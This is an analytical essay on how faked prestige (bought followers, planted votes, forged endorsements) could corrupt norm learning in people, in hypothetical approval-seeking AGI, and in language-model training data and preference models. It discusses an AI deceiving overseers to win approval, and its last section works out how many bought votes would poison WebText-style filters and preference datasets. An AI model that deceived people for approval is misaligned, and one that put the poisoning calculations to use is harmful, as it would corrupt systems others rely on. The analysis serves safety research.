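A machine that seeks approval might get it by deception. Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) considers a proposal from the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Abram Demski to prevent this. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposed method of building approval-directed agents, which Byrnes doubts would work.) The machine would judge each plan by what a person would think of it now, instead of by the praise the plan would eventually bring. A person would be appalled today by a plan to brainwash them into praising the machine, so the machine would reject the plan even if it could succeed. Even one person going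 about daily life considers millions of plans a year. No human could judge that many, so the machine would need a learned stand-in for the person.

Byrnes thinks people already carry such stand-ins in their heads. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in his own honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and could perhaps trick him into giving it. But as soon as he considers this, he imagines what Hugh would think, and the plan feels bad. Hugh needn't be in the room, or even exist, since people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. If Alex stands for the machine and Hugh for its supervisor, the imagined Hugh helps protect the real one from manipulation, though Alex may still go ahead if his other motives are strong enough.

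The imagined Hugh doesn't protect Alex from anybody else. Byrnes remarks in a footnote that what matters is what Alex believes his idol values, not what the idol really values. He doesn't consider there that an attacker could exploit this by misreporting what an admired person approves of. If a forged message convinces Alex that Hugh sees no harm in lying to beginners, the imagined Hugh will approve of the lies and Alex will be proud of them. The real Hugh could correct Alex if asked, but if the idol were dead or fictional, nobody could correct him with the same authority.

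### What makes a person's approval count

Some people's approval matters much more than others'. Byrnes says that he wants a person's approval in proportion to the physiological arousal (bodily alertness, such as a quickened pulse) he feels when he thinks of her, as long as he sees her as a friend. In his theory, arousal tracks how important an encounter seems. If he sees her as an enemy, the arousal makes him want to pick a fight with her instead. He suggests that her approval would also matter more to him if she often talked about something he finds exciting.

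This account doesn't mention follower counts, and neither of Byrnes's posts discusses counterfeit prestige, but a crowd could still make its favourite seem important. Many people's hearts beat faster when they meet a celebrity, and Byrnes lists celebrities among the people whose tastes others adopt. If fame by itself causes arousal, buying a reputation for a stranger would make that stranger's approval matter more. Experiments would be needed to show whether seeing a large follower count on a screen has the same effect as meeting a famous person.

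A crowd could also approve of the learner directly. Suppose thoughts of Hugh produce a hundred times as much arousal in Alex as thoughts of an unknown account. If approvals added up, a hundred purchased accounts cheering Alex's mockery would balance Hugh's disapproval of it. Byrnes doesn't say whether they add up, and someone who barely notices strangers might feel nothing however many cheered.

In a machine, the answer would depend on the code. An AGI has no pulse to indicate arousal, so its programmers would need a substitute, and Byrnes's outline of how to build social instincts doesn't specify one. If they used the size of a person's audience, an attacker could buy influence directly. The machine would also have to detect people, for which Byrnes suggests ordinary machine-learning tools that respond to cues such as faces and speech. He worries that a machine might wrongly extend its concern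 to things like teddy bears. Software that makes that mistake might also take computer-generated faces for people, and so treat false admirers as real.

Byrnes considers fixing the machine's friend-or-enemy setting so that everyone always counts as a friend. This would leave out spite, but it could also remove a defence that people have against fake prestige. A person who learns that her idol bought his followers may turn against him, and then his approval stops being rewarding. A machine with the fixed setting couldn't turn against him, although it might still lose interest in him. Byrnes has a different concern, that a machine without spite might be unable to simulate other people's feelings, so he isn't sure that designers can leave spite out altogether.

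### Pride that starts with a person or with a desire

Byrnes describes two routes by which someone might come to take pride in a trait, which he regards as the ends of a spectrum. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities love wine. His friends are pleased when he talks about wine, which he finds rewarding, and after a while just imagining their pleasure is enough to reward him.

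On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he sees other people enthuse about it, he gets excited, and the excitement blends into admiration for them. He then feels proud to be someone they would like. Byrnes thinks some kind of cross-talk between Bob's own thoughts may produce the same pride, but is unsure how it works.

Byrnes finds the desire-first route more promising, for reasons that concern machines deceiving people rather than people deceiving machines. On the person-first route, developers could make a machine care about Hugh's approval but couldn't control how it sought that approval. Hugh might praise both honest work and work that only looks good, so the machine would learn to pursue his expressions of approval. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes expects the machine to end up with an ordinary craving for status and a willingness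 to lie, cheat and steal for it. Developers could try to freeze its motives after it had learned good ways of winning approval and before it learned bad ones, but he doubts that the good ones would come first.

Byrnes's main example of the desire-first route is a machine that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding. It might come to take pride in being honest and clear with others. He calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and admits that he is partly describing himself. He concedes that the mechanism looks convoluted. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

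The desire-first route has an advantage against an attacker who buys followers, though Byrnes doesn't mention it. The learner admires people who share her enthusiasm, and a follower count is poor evidence of that. An attacker who wanted to impress a machine that loves understanding would have to offer explanations that seemed to make sense of things, which are harder to buy than followers.

But this protects only the norms that grow out of the original desire. A newcomer who admired the forum's star for his posts about Saturn's rings could still copy his contempt for beginners along with his enthusiasm. Byrnes sketches a desire-first route to compassion, in which everyone learns that it is good to be around compassionate people and then comes to take pride in being compassionate. A machine that had never needed anyone's compassion might not learn this as easily.

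### Letting developers choose whom the machine admires

Byrnes would still give the machine some desire for the approval of real people, because it has to share its insights with them and because the desire might lead it to respect their wishes. People would talk with the machine and judge its work. Developers could use video classifiers, programs that recognise people or things in a video, to "pick and choose" whose approval it wanted. Byrnes points out that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

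If this worked, it would defeat the simplest attacks. The machine would seek Hugh's approval because the software had recognised Hugh, so making somebody else popular would not change whose approval it sought. An attacker would have to forge Hugh's likeness or influence either Hugh or the people who choose him.

Byrnes calls the classifiers "straightforward" and doesn't discuss attempts to fool them. A classifier that goes by face and voice might accept a good forgery. Byrnes would have the machine watch a lot of YouTube, where almost anyone can post a video, so a forged video could give the machine a false idea of what Hugh values and corrupt the imagined Hugh. He notes that watching videos can't produce Approval Reward, which depends on someone reacting to the machine in particular. To fake Hugh's approval as well, an attacker would have to impersonate him in a live conversation.

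Hugh also learns norms from other people, so an attacker who couldn't reach the machine could show him fake signs of esteem for a third person and wait for Hugh's opinions to shift. The machine would then learn the attacker's norm even if its classifier worked perfectly.

Someone also has to choose Hugh. Developers can't watch every candidate for years, so they would probably go by reputation, and forged signs of esteem could mislead them too. Whoever chooses has great influence over what the machine learns, as with choosing the trusted starting accounts in a reputation system. Byrnes expects the builders of brain-like AGI, who would make this choice, to dismiss the risk of human extinction, and he doubts that any plan will work for a team that isn't inclined to think rigorously about safety.

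The developers would then have to decide whether their choice was final. Byrnes describes a general dilemma about the signals that teach a machine what is good. If the machine keeps learning from them, it eventually meets new situations in which they no longer match what the developers meant. If it stops, the old lessons lose their meaning as the world changes and the machine discovers more. Continued learning from exemplars would let developers replace a Hugh who turned out to be a fraud, but it would also give attackers more chances. Stopping would block later attacks but preserve the effects of earlier ones. Byrnes leans towards continued learning, which people already do.

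### How a false idol might come to light

Impostors may not last long enough to do much harm. People who pose as billionaires, for instance, tend to get caught and lose the esteem they gained. Byrnes remarks in another context that errors of belief are unlikely to last very long in a smart AGI, which supports this reply. Mistaking a thousand fake accounts for a thousand admirers is such an error, and a machine that could inspect the accounts might notice it sooner than a person would.

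But we only know about the impostors who failed, so we can't tell how many succeed. The attacker may also have promoted someone who sincerely holds the norm, in which case an investigation would find fake followers but no impostor. Learning the truth about an idol also doesn't automatically undo his influence. By the time the forum newcomer finds out about the purchased followers, she may have spent months mocking beginners and come to think of herself as someone with high standards.

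A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raised a different problem, that no feedback loop exists to correct imagined approval if it diverges from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post contains no plan, and that he studies human pride to learn how it works, as the Wright brothers learned from birds without copying them. He added that this kind of pride is rooted in a lifetime of real approval from other people.

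In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist debate whether virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power. The pessimist says that in the long run pride needs real experiences to anchor it, including getting caught, and that people's thinking and behavior deteriorate without social contact or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that engineers might be able to change whatever makes the anchoring necessary. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives could survive, but only in a certain kind of setup.

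Neither character considers that an attacker could also forge the anchoring experiences. Talking with Hugh will help Alex if he has the wrong idea of Hugh, but more feedback will make Alex worse if it comes from a crowd that an attacker controls. Accepting feedback from everyone lets anyone willing to pay introduce new mistakes into a machine, but a machine that gets no feedback keeps the mistakes it starts with.

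Approval can also mislead a learner when nobody has faked it. Comments on Byrnes's post about Alex and Hugh suggest that imagined approval has similar limits to approval from a collective or a dominant culture, and mention governments that deceive their citizens on a large scale. A government that controls what people hear about a national hero can largely decide what he seems to approve of, without having to buy him any admirers.

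One commenter asks what would happen if an AI came to want the approval of a collective of AIs instead of people, and the collective's values drifted. Each member might approve sincerely, but if they were all copies of one system, they would share its errors, and approval from ten thousand of them would be worth little more than approval from one.

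## Experiments on people shown real and planted signs of prestige

Nobody can yet test a machine with human-like social instincts, but researchers have shown children, quiz players and Twitter users signs that others admire or copy someone, and recorded whether the signs changed their behavior. In some experiments the signs came from other participants' real choices, and in others the researchers planted them. Most of this work concerns toys, facts or songs, not norms. The main exceptions are a study of racist abuse on Twitter, which used purchased fake followers, and a study of conflict in schools, which relied on students who were already popular.

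### Children who watched staged bystanders

Chudek and colleagues showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. For ten seconds, two bystanders watched one of the adults and ignored the other. Each adult then appeared alone and chose between two options, such as blocks or balls to use with an unfamiliar toy, and the child faced the same choice. The odds that a child would follow an adult were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. With so few children, the estimate is imprecise, and anything from 1.2 to 4.6 times would fit the data.

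The bystanders were acting, so a few seconds of fake attention were enough to influence the children. A second study, with 48 children, found that prestige carried over little from one domain to another. Children followed the watched adult 69% of the time when the test was in the domain where bystanders had watched her, either objects or food. When it was in the other domain, they followed her 52% of the time, which is hardly different from guessing. In one test, each adult reached for a different handle on a machine that dispensed stickers. The machine gave a sticker whichever handle the child used, so children who followed the watched adult could not find out that her choice was no better.

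The children also couldn't say what had influenced them. When the researchers asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 picked one of the adults, and 12 of those were right. The children didn't prefer the watched adult as a playmate, either. Chudek and colleagues conclude that the children were influenced without being aware of it. If this is also true of adults, asking people in surveys whether follower counts affect them will miss some of the effect.

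A later study by Chudek and other colleagues weakens the case. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, it showed children aged two to seven how to get stickers out of a puzzle box, with some pointless steps mixed in. Bystanders again watched one adult closely and ignored the other, but the children copied the pointless steps equally often from both. This result matters more for norms than the earlier ones because copying a respected person's pointless steps is closer to following a custom than choosing a toy is.

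In another experiment, five-year-olds did copy more pointless steps from their head teacher than from a researcher or a stranger. But they knew the head teacher well and were under the head teacher's authority, so they may have been obeying rather than copying out of admiration.

### Quiz players who could see whom others had copied

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) recruited 269 people for an online quiz and planted no signs of prestige. Participants played in groups of about ten and faced 100 questions on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. On each question, a player could answer or copy another player's answer. Anyone who scored over 85% won $20.

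For the first 40 questions, players in two of the three conditions could see the scores of the people they might copy. They chose the highest scorer available 94% of the time, so how often someone had been copied became a fair sign of how much that person knew. In the control condition, players saw only random ID numbers, so how often someone had been copied had nothing to do with knowledge.

For the remaining 60 questions, players who asked for help could choose which information to see. Players whose counts were meaningful strongly preferred the counts to ID numbers, but preferred actual scores to the counts when scores were available. The theory of prestige-biased learning predicts this pattern.

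The control group is the most relevant to fake prestige because its counts were worthless. Brand and colleagues found no strong evidence that these players preferred the counts to ID numbers. But their central estimate, converted to a percentage, is that players chose the counts about 83% of the time, with a plausible range of 45% to 97%, so the results are compatible with a strong preference for meaningless popularity. These players had good reason to suspect that the counts meant nothing, because they had themselves chosen whom to copy by ID number. A newcomer to a forum lacks that reason for suspicion, having not seen how its star acquired his followers.

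The players didn't copy much in any condition, although copying carried no penalty. They asked for help on 9% of the later questions in the control condition and 13.5% to 15% in the others. People who trust their own answers give an attacker fewer chances. But the most knowledgeable players could also go unnoticed. The three highest scorers in the experiment were all in the control condition, where nobody could see their scores, and other players copied them only two, three and five times.

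A second experiment tested whether prestige carries over from one subject to another. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, ran a similar quiz with 397 people. A player who wanted help with a geography question might see how often others had copied each person on geography, on all topics or on a different topic, such as art. Players strongly preferred counts from the same topic. When those weren't available, they preferred counts from all topics to counts from a different one.

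But players who had to choose between counts from another topic and random ID numbers chose the other topic about 89% of the time, which was fairly sensible because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on the others. Players didn't know how strong this connection was, though, and they asked for help on only 7% of questions, compared with 14% to 20% when better information was available. The result suggests that an attacker who built up someone's name in photography to spread a norm would have the most success with learners who know of nobody better to learn from, although norms might spread differently from quiz answers, which are facts.

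Groups whose members know one another may be harder to mislead. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* describes a study of volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs. Members' prestige was related to formal positions such as captain or secretary, but not to their scores on a quiz. When each group nominated someone to play a bonus round for the group, members chose the person with the highest score rather than the one they most respected.

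### How steeply influence rises with popularity

If influence grows faster than popularity, a small number of fake followers can have a large effect. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how fast influence grows with popularity. They recruited 800 people in groups of ten, showed them 80 blue and yellow dots for one second at a time, and asked them which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and people got it right about 65% of the time.

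After ten rounds alone, participants played 40 rounds in which they made their own judgement and then had to copy someone. An anonymous table listed how often the group had copied each member and how accurate each had recently been. The researchers varied how many rounds the accuracy figure covered, from one to ten. After excluding unusable data, they had 20,035 decisions from 638 people.

Morgan and colleagues describe the strength of the prestige effect with an exponent, which they estimate from their experiment at 2.76. Nakata and colleagues use a similar exponent, ξ, in their simulation but never set it above 1. At 2.76, someone who has been copied twice as often as a rival gets nearly seven times as much of the influence that comes from prestige.

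The earlier estimate was that twenty fake choices would lead 17 or 18 of 100 real people to copy someone. With an exponent of 2.76 instead of 1, the estimate rises to about 98. That figure is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that people consider only popularity, whereas participants in the experiment also looked at accuracy. Participants also could not choose to copy nobody.

Participants gave prestige more than three times as much weight as accuracy when the accuracy figure covered only one round, but less than half as much when it covered ten.

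Prestige was least informative when people relied on it most. In the groups with one round of accuracy data, it was at best weakly related to skill, and several poor players became popular. In the other groups, it did identify better players. Earlier participants in the one-round groups had also had almost no information, so their choices were of little use to others. The same problem could arise with norms, which people often can't judge for themselves.

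People may also discount prestige. Morgan and colleagues simulated how prestige-based learning would evolve, and the simulated people always gave prestige more weight than accuracy. Real participants did so only when accuracy information was poorest. The researchers suggest that people have learned that irrelevant factors can distort prestige in real life, which never happened in the simulation. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, people already make some allowance for undeserved prestige.

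Some communities also keep people from gaining too much prestige. Morgan and colleagues mention the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in southern Africa who insult the meat a successful hunter brings home, and the Aché of Paraguay, whose hunters leave their kills outside camp for others to find. A platform that displays follower counts beside every name does roughly the opposite, since it draws attention to prestige.

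### Whether people have a special bias towards the admired

Even when the signs of prestige are real, it is unclear how much of this behaviour needs a special explanation. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that the ethnographic record contains little evidence that people preferentially copy those with prestige, though they add that earlier anthropologists may not have looked for it.

The philosopher Azita Chellappoo goes further in *Rethinking prestige bias* (2020), arguing that researchers narrow the concept of prestige to fit the theory and then treat the results as support for it. In everyday speech, a prestigious person has high status and enjoys the benefits that go with it. Few people would call someone prestigious because two strangers had looked at her for ten seconds or four people had copied her quiz answers. Experiments with such cues may therefore be weak evidence of how people respond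 to a famous scientist or a village elder.

Chellappoo also proposes a simpler explanation, that someone thinking about how to reach a goal will often follow a popular person because popularity is the best evidence available. This requires no evolved bias. Brand and colleagues' players behaved much like this, using popularity when it was informative and ignoring it when they could see the scores. Morgan and colleagues' participants also shifted their attention towards accuracy as it became more reliable. The explanation fits less well for the children who couldn't remember whom the bystanders had watched, because they don't seem to have reasoned from evidence they were aware of.

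How to protect people depends on which explanation is right. Someone who follows a popular person for a reason should stop when she learns that he bought his followers, because her reason is gone, but someone with an automatic bias might still be influenced. An experiment could distinguish the two by revealing the fraud halfway through, but none of the studies described so far did this. The answer probably differs between people and between norms.

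### False popularity among arrowheads, songs and comments

In the arrowhead experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, adults designed virtual arrowheads on a computer over three hunting seasons. They could improve a design themselves or copy one of four others, and they could see how long other participants had supposedly looked at each design. Brand and colleagues note that these viewing times were fictional. People were more likely to copy the designs with longer times.

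In the last season, participants could also see how well each design had scored. They still used the fictional times about as much as the scores, which contradicts the finding from the quizzes. Two seasons of practice may have accustomed them to the times. If so, people who have relied on a false cue may be slow to give it up when a better one becomes available. Someone who has spent years judging people by their followers might respond the same way.

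In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) set up a website where 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Once the songs had real download counts, the researchers reversed the counts for some of the later visitors, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. They then let new downloads add to the false counts.

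For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real, because visitors listened to what seemed popular and some then downloaded it. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole. People also downloaded fewer songs overall when the counts were false. The best songs could recover because visitors could judge a song within minutes of hearing it, which people can seldom do with a norm.

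A planted vote can also influence how people express approval. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments on a news site a single positive or negative vote over five months. The first person to see a comment with a planted positive vote was 32% more likely to vote for it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Planted negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. The positive effect appeared in only some topics, including politics.

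On that site, then, attackers would have gained more by praising their own candidate than by disparaging a rival, but this doesn't seem to be true everywhere. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger (2017) ran a similar experiment on the social news site Reddit, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. A planted positive vote raised the final ratings of posts by 11% but had no effect on the ratings of comments. Planted negative votes lowered the ratings of both.

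Votes are more relevant to norms than downloads are, because they show newcomers what a community approves of. However, both experiments measured how people rated a comment, not how they behaved afterwards. If a cruel joke gets a few extra votes, readers may conclude that cruelty is welcome, or they may just vote for that joke and forget it.

### When the better option recovers

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, describes how false popularity can correct itself if enough people ignore it. Many people choose whatever is popular, but a substantial number choose the better option instead. Their choices make that option look a little more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead.

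A calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose 100 people have chosen between two songs, and 90 of them took the worse one. Of the newcomers, 30% choose the better song regardless of popularity, and the other 70% choose each song in proportion to its current share. On average, the better song takes the lead after roughly 600 more choices. But if that 70% always choose whichever song is ahead, the better song gets only 30% of new choices and never catches up. So if most people read a ranked list only from the top, the list could preserve an error that displaying exact shares would correct.

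The process also needs people who can tell which option is better. This is easy to arrange with songs, but with norms, the resisters would need an independent sense of how people ought to behave, perhaps from their families or another community. Many newcomers to the astronomy forum will stay patient whatever its star does if they have all been patient teachers elsewhere, but he may meet less opposition if they are all teenagers on their first forum.

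### A bought following and a racist slur

The most direct test of fake prestige on a norm used it to discourage racist slurs. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), the political scientist Kevin Munger found about 240 white men on Twitter who had directed a racist slur at other users. He then replied to most of them from an account he controlled, reminding each man that such language hurts real people. The rest were a control group and got no reply.

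All of Munger's accounts appeared to belong to men. Each account's name and the skin colour of its cartoon profile picture suggested that the owner was either white or black. Munger bought about 500 followers each for some of the accounts, while the others had almost none.

Only replies from an apparently white man with 500 followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur. Over the following week, the men who got these replies used it about 0.3 times a day less than the control group. Replies from black accounts with bought followers, or from white accounts without them, had no significant effect. Munger tracked the men for two months, and the reduction was clearest in the early weeks and had faded by the end.

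The men didn't know they were in an experiment, and Munger measured what they wrote rather than what they said they would do. His fake followers were also the ordinary kind that people can buy. His experiment is therefore better evidence about counterfeit prestige and norms than any of the quizzes, but it doesn't establish whether prestige caused the effect.

Few people would admire a stranger for having five hundred followers. The follower count may have only made the account look real, since an account with three followers could easily belong to a bot or a troll. The men may also have thought more people were watching, and stopped out of embarrassment rather than respect. That would be closer to dominance than to prestige, because it depends on what the audience might do to them.

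Each condition contained only around fifty men. An effect can be significant in one condition and not in another even when its size is similar in both, so the evidence that replies reduced use of the slur is stronger than the evidence that follower count changed the effect. The men may also have switched to other insults, which a count of one word wouldn't detect.

About a third of the men had put some personal information in their profiles, and those of them who got a reply from a black account with few followers used the slur more afterwards. A rebuke from someone they saw as a low-status outsider may have provoked them. An attacker could exploit this by making opponents of a harmful norm look unimpressive, which costs even less than buying followers for its supporters.

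Munger was also reminding people of a norm they almost certainly knew. Most Americans know that others object to the slur, and someone who uses it to abuse strangers may be counting on that objection. It may be much harder to introduce a new norm, or to persuade people that something they consider cruel is acceptable. But an attacker who wants people to mock beginners might have an easier task than Munger did, because mocking beginners takes less effort than giving up a habit.

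Later experiments have focused more on what the replies say than on how many followers the replier has. In *Don't @ Me* (2021), Munger replied to people who were abusing political opponents, varying the moral content of his messages. Over the first week, messages with moral appeals reduced incivility more than messages without them, though he found no significant effect on the first day. In *#No2Sectarianism* (2020), Alexandra Siegel and Vivienne Badaan replied to Arabic-speaking Twitter users who had posted sectarian hate speech. The messages that worked most consistently appealed to a shared religious identity and had the endorsement of religious leaders.

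Siegel and Badaan's result is relevant to an attacker who misreports what admired people approve of. If a leader's endorsement makes a message promoting tolerance more effective, a forged endorsement might do the same for one promoting hatred. Their experiment didn't test forged endorsements, and neither study repeated Munger's comparison of accounts with and without bought followers. The evidence that bought followers help to change a norm therefore comes largely from his first experiment.

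### Students whom other students already watched

In *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tested the influence of people with real standing. They first asked the 24,191 students at 56 New Jersey middle schools which schoolmates they chose to spend time with. They called the students named most often "social referents", on the theory that others look to them to learn what is normal.

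The researchers then picked half of the schools at random and selected a random group of 20 to 32 students in each. They encouraged these students to take a public stand against the kinds of conflict they saw around them. For example, the students made posters and gave orange wristbands to people they had seen doing something friendly.

Over the school year, schools with the programme had 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than the others. The reduction was larger where the group contained more social referents. Because the groups were chosen at random, the number of referents in each was largely due to chance, so the larger reduction probably wasn't because some schools already had more popular or better-behaved students. Students connected to referents also came to see conflict as less normal at their school, which suggests that the referents changed the norm as well as individual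 behaviour.

Disciplinary reports are an imperfect measure because they depend on what teachers notice and choose to write down. But they are better than asking students whether they have become kinder, and they cover a whole year.

Bought followers probably would not have the same effect. The referents saw their schoolmates every day, and their schoolmates could see whether they followed their own advice. They also risked some of their popularity by taking a stand, which made the stand more credible. A stranger with purchased followers has none of these advantages. Being popular as a companion also differs somewhat from being admired, though the two probably overlap at that age.

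The experiment shows that an outsider can change norms by recruiting people whom others already watch. Paluck and colleagues did this openly and for a good cause, but someone with worse intentions could pay popular students to make cruelty look normal without needing any fake followers.

People also learn many norms before they can choose whom to admire. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of Fijian villages, where women avoid certain foods while pregnant or breastfeeding. Women had learned these taboos mainly from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter had also learned some from "wise women", whom the researchers regarded as prestigious, and almost a third from village elders. A false wise woman in such a village would have to compete with what her listeners had heard from their families. People haven't learned from their families how to behave on a new website, so counterfeit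 prestige may have more influence there.

### What a sustained campaign might do

In most of these experiments, researchers planted a sign once and watched what followed. Salganik and Watts reversed the counts and then let real downloads accumulate, and Muchnik and colleagues added one vote to each comment they treated. An attacker who wanted a norm to last could keep adding fakes. In the example with two songs, the better one catches up because 30% of newcomers choose it regardless of the counts. If someone keeps adding more than 30 fake choices of the worse song for every 100 real choices, the worse song stays ahead indefinitely. With 20 for every 100, the better song still wins, but it takes longer.

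The attacker would therefore need more resources in a larger community, unless most people follow only the leader, in which case he could stop once he had made his candidate the leader. A long campaign also gives people more time to notice it. Experimenters would struggle to test either effect, because they would have to deceive a community for months to make its members behave worse, and an ethics committee would be right to refuse.

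The experiments were also short, and none shows that people keep a norm for years or teach it to anyone else. The quizzes lasted one session, Munger's measurements two months, and Paluck and colleagues' a school year. Duration matters because, in Henrich and colleagues' model of leadership, cooperation spreads only if followers keep the habit they copied. To find out whether someone had adopted a norm as her own, researchers would have to remove the apparent admirers and see how she behaved in private when following it required a sacrifice. Munger could count the slurs a man posted from one public account, but not any he posted from another account or said at home.

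## Popularity as a filter on what AI systems are trained on

Today's language models learn by predicting text, first from a very large collection (pretraining) and then from smaller sets that developers choose to shape the models' behaviour (fine-tuning). The models feel no admiration, so nobody can impress them the way a star impresses a forum newcomer. But developers can't read the whole web to choose the text for pretraining, so some have used votes to select it.

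The model is usually trained on the text but not the votes. If the newcomer finds out that her idol bought his followers, she can reconsider what she learned from him. A model has no record of why a text was in its training data, so its developers would have to find the mistake themselves and perhaps retrain it.

Depending on the developer's rule, a bought vote might let a text into the collection, make the text count for more, or change which of two answers the model learns to score higher. The published rules are exact enough to calculate these effects, but the calculations are not records of real attacks.

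### A threshold of three points

OpenAI needed a large amount of varied web text for GPT-2, the language model it announced in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, contained too much unintelligible text and would have cost too much to sort by hand. They instead used Reddit, where people post links and vote on them, and collected every outside page linked in a post with at least 3 karma (points from votes). The resulting dataset, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained about 8 million documents after cleaning.

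Radford and colleagues treated the threshold as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", so even an honest vote was weak evidence of admiration. *WebText Background*, written for OpenWebText2, an open project that recreated the dataset, calls Reddit's voting "decentralized curation", which is accurate only if the voters are separate people.

A Reddit post starts with one point, so it reaches the 3 points WebText required once it has two more upvotes than downvotes. Two fake accounts could have brought a page into the dataset. More votes would have changed nothing, and posting the link again wouldn't have helped because OpenAI removed duplicates.

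To see what a few votes could do under such a rule, suppose people have posted links to 100 essays on how to treat beginners, 60 recommending patience and 40 recommending mockery.

| Score of the post | Essays recommending patience | Essays recommending mockery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 or more | 30 | 5 |

With honest votes, 35 essays enter the collection and 14% of them recommend mockery. An attacker can raise that to 33% by buying one vote for each of the ten mocking essays with a score of 2. If he also buys two votes for each of the 25 mocking essays still left out, for a total of 60 votes, all 40 mocking essays get in and make up 57% of the collection. Giving all 60 votes to one essay that already had 3 points would not have changed the collection, because that essay was already in it.

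The attacker here only has to get many essays past a low popularity threshold. He doesn't have to overtake a leader or make any essay look popular to a human reader. But the essays would be a tiny part of 8 million documents, many of which would also show people treating beginners well or badly. Getting the essays into the data is therefore easier than changing what the model learns from all of it.

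### Votes that label one answer better than another

Votes can have a more direct effect on a preference model, a program that scores how good each response is. Developers can use these scores as rewards when they train an assistant, so errors in the scores can affect how the assistant behaves.

Paying people to compare responses is expensive, so Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first trained preference models on data from public websites, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of human judgements. They took 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit. They also took 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where the "better" text was the version that an editor had restored after suspected vandalism.

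On Reddit, the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one, so a single bought vote could decide a close pair. The Stack Exchange rule was less sensitive. An answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. Answers with five and ten upvotes both scored 3, and the researchers used only pairs with different scores. An attacker would need to add six upvotes to the answer with five to raise its score to 4. Acceptance by the questioner would also raise it to 4, without any added votes.

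The model learns from each pair by trying to reduce a penalty:

penalty = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

Here r_better and r_worse are the scores the model currently gives the two answers. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69. If the better answer scores two points higher, the penalty falls to 0.13. If bought votes have switched the labels, the same scores produce a penalty of 2.13, and training pushes the model to reverse its ranking. The formula doesn't include the number of votes, so an answer that barely wins counts as much in training as one that wins by thousands.

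Askell and colleagues also trained the model to predict the text of the better answer, which improved the results. The model would therefore learn both to score a falsely promoted answer higher and to imitate it. The Reddit text included each writer's username, so a model could in principle learn that a certain person's comments tend to win, which is close to learning who has prestige. But few names would appear often enough among a million pairs to make much difference.

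Some of these votes concerned norms, since the researchers included Reddit communities about social skills, relationship advice and philosophy. The researchers then tested the models on several tasks, including five sets of ethics questions, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. Averaged over all the tasks, models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needed fewer examples if they had first been trained on the website pairs. This may be because popular answers carry useful information about morality, or because the training taught the models a more general ability to tell good text from bad. Nobody had tampered with the votes, and the tests measured accuracy, not how an assistant would behave.

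A side experiment in the same paper suggests what corrupted votes might do. The researchers ranked 676 symbols in an arbitrary order and trained preference models on copies of the ranking with more and more random swaps. They then taught each model the correct ranking. Later training could correct a bad ranking, but models that had started with more swaps needed more examples, and training first on a badly scrambled ranking was worse than skipping that first step. An attacker's errors, unlike random swaps, would all push in the same direction and might be harder to correct.

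### A comment that can't lose

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset for training models to give helpful answers. It holds 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. Early comments on Reddit get more votes partly because more people see them, so the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, and they labelled that comment as preferred. The post also needed a score of at least 10, and each comment at least 2.

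This corrects a real bias, but it also makes bought votes more useful on late comments than on early ones. An earlier comment can never beat a later one, so votes for it can only remove pairs that it would have lost. The last comment on a post can't lose, because each pair that contains it either counts in its favour or isn't in the dataset. The researchers took up to 50 comments from each post, so one late comment with enough bought votes could win 49 pairs.

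Their advice to users would limit some of the damage. They suggest capping the number of pairs from any one post, and their own example uses no more than five. They also suggest keeping only pairs in which the winner has, say, twice the loser's score, because large margins give a clearer signal. This filter would make an attack more expensive, but a large margin that someone had bought would count as especially good evidence.

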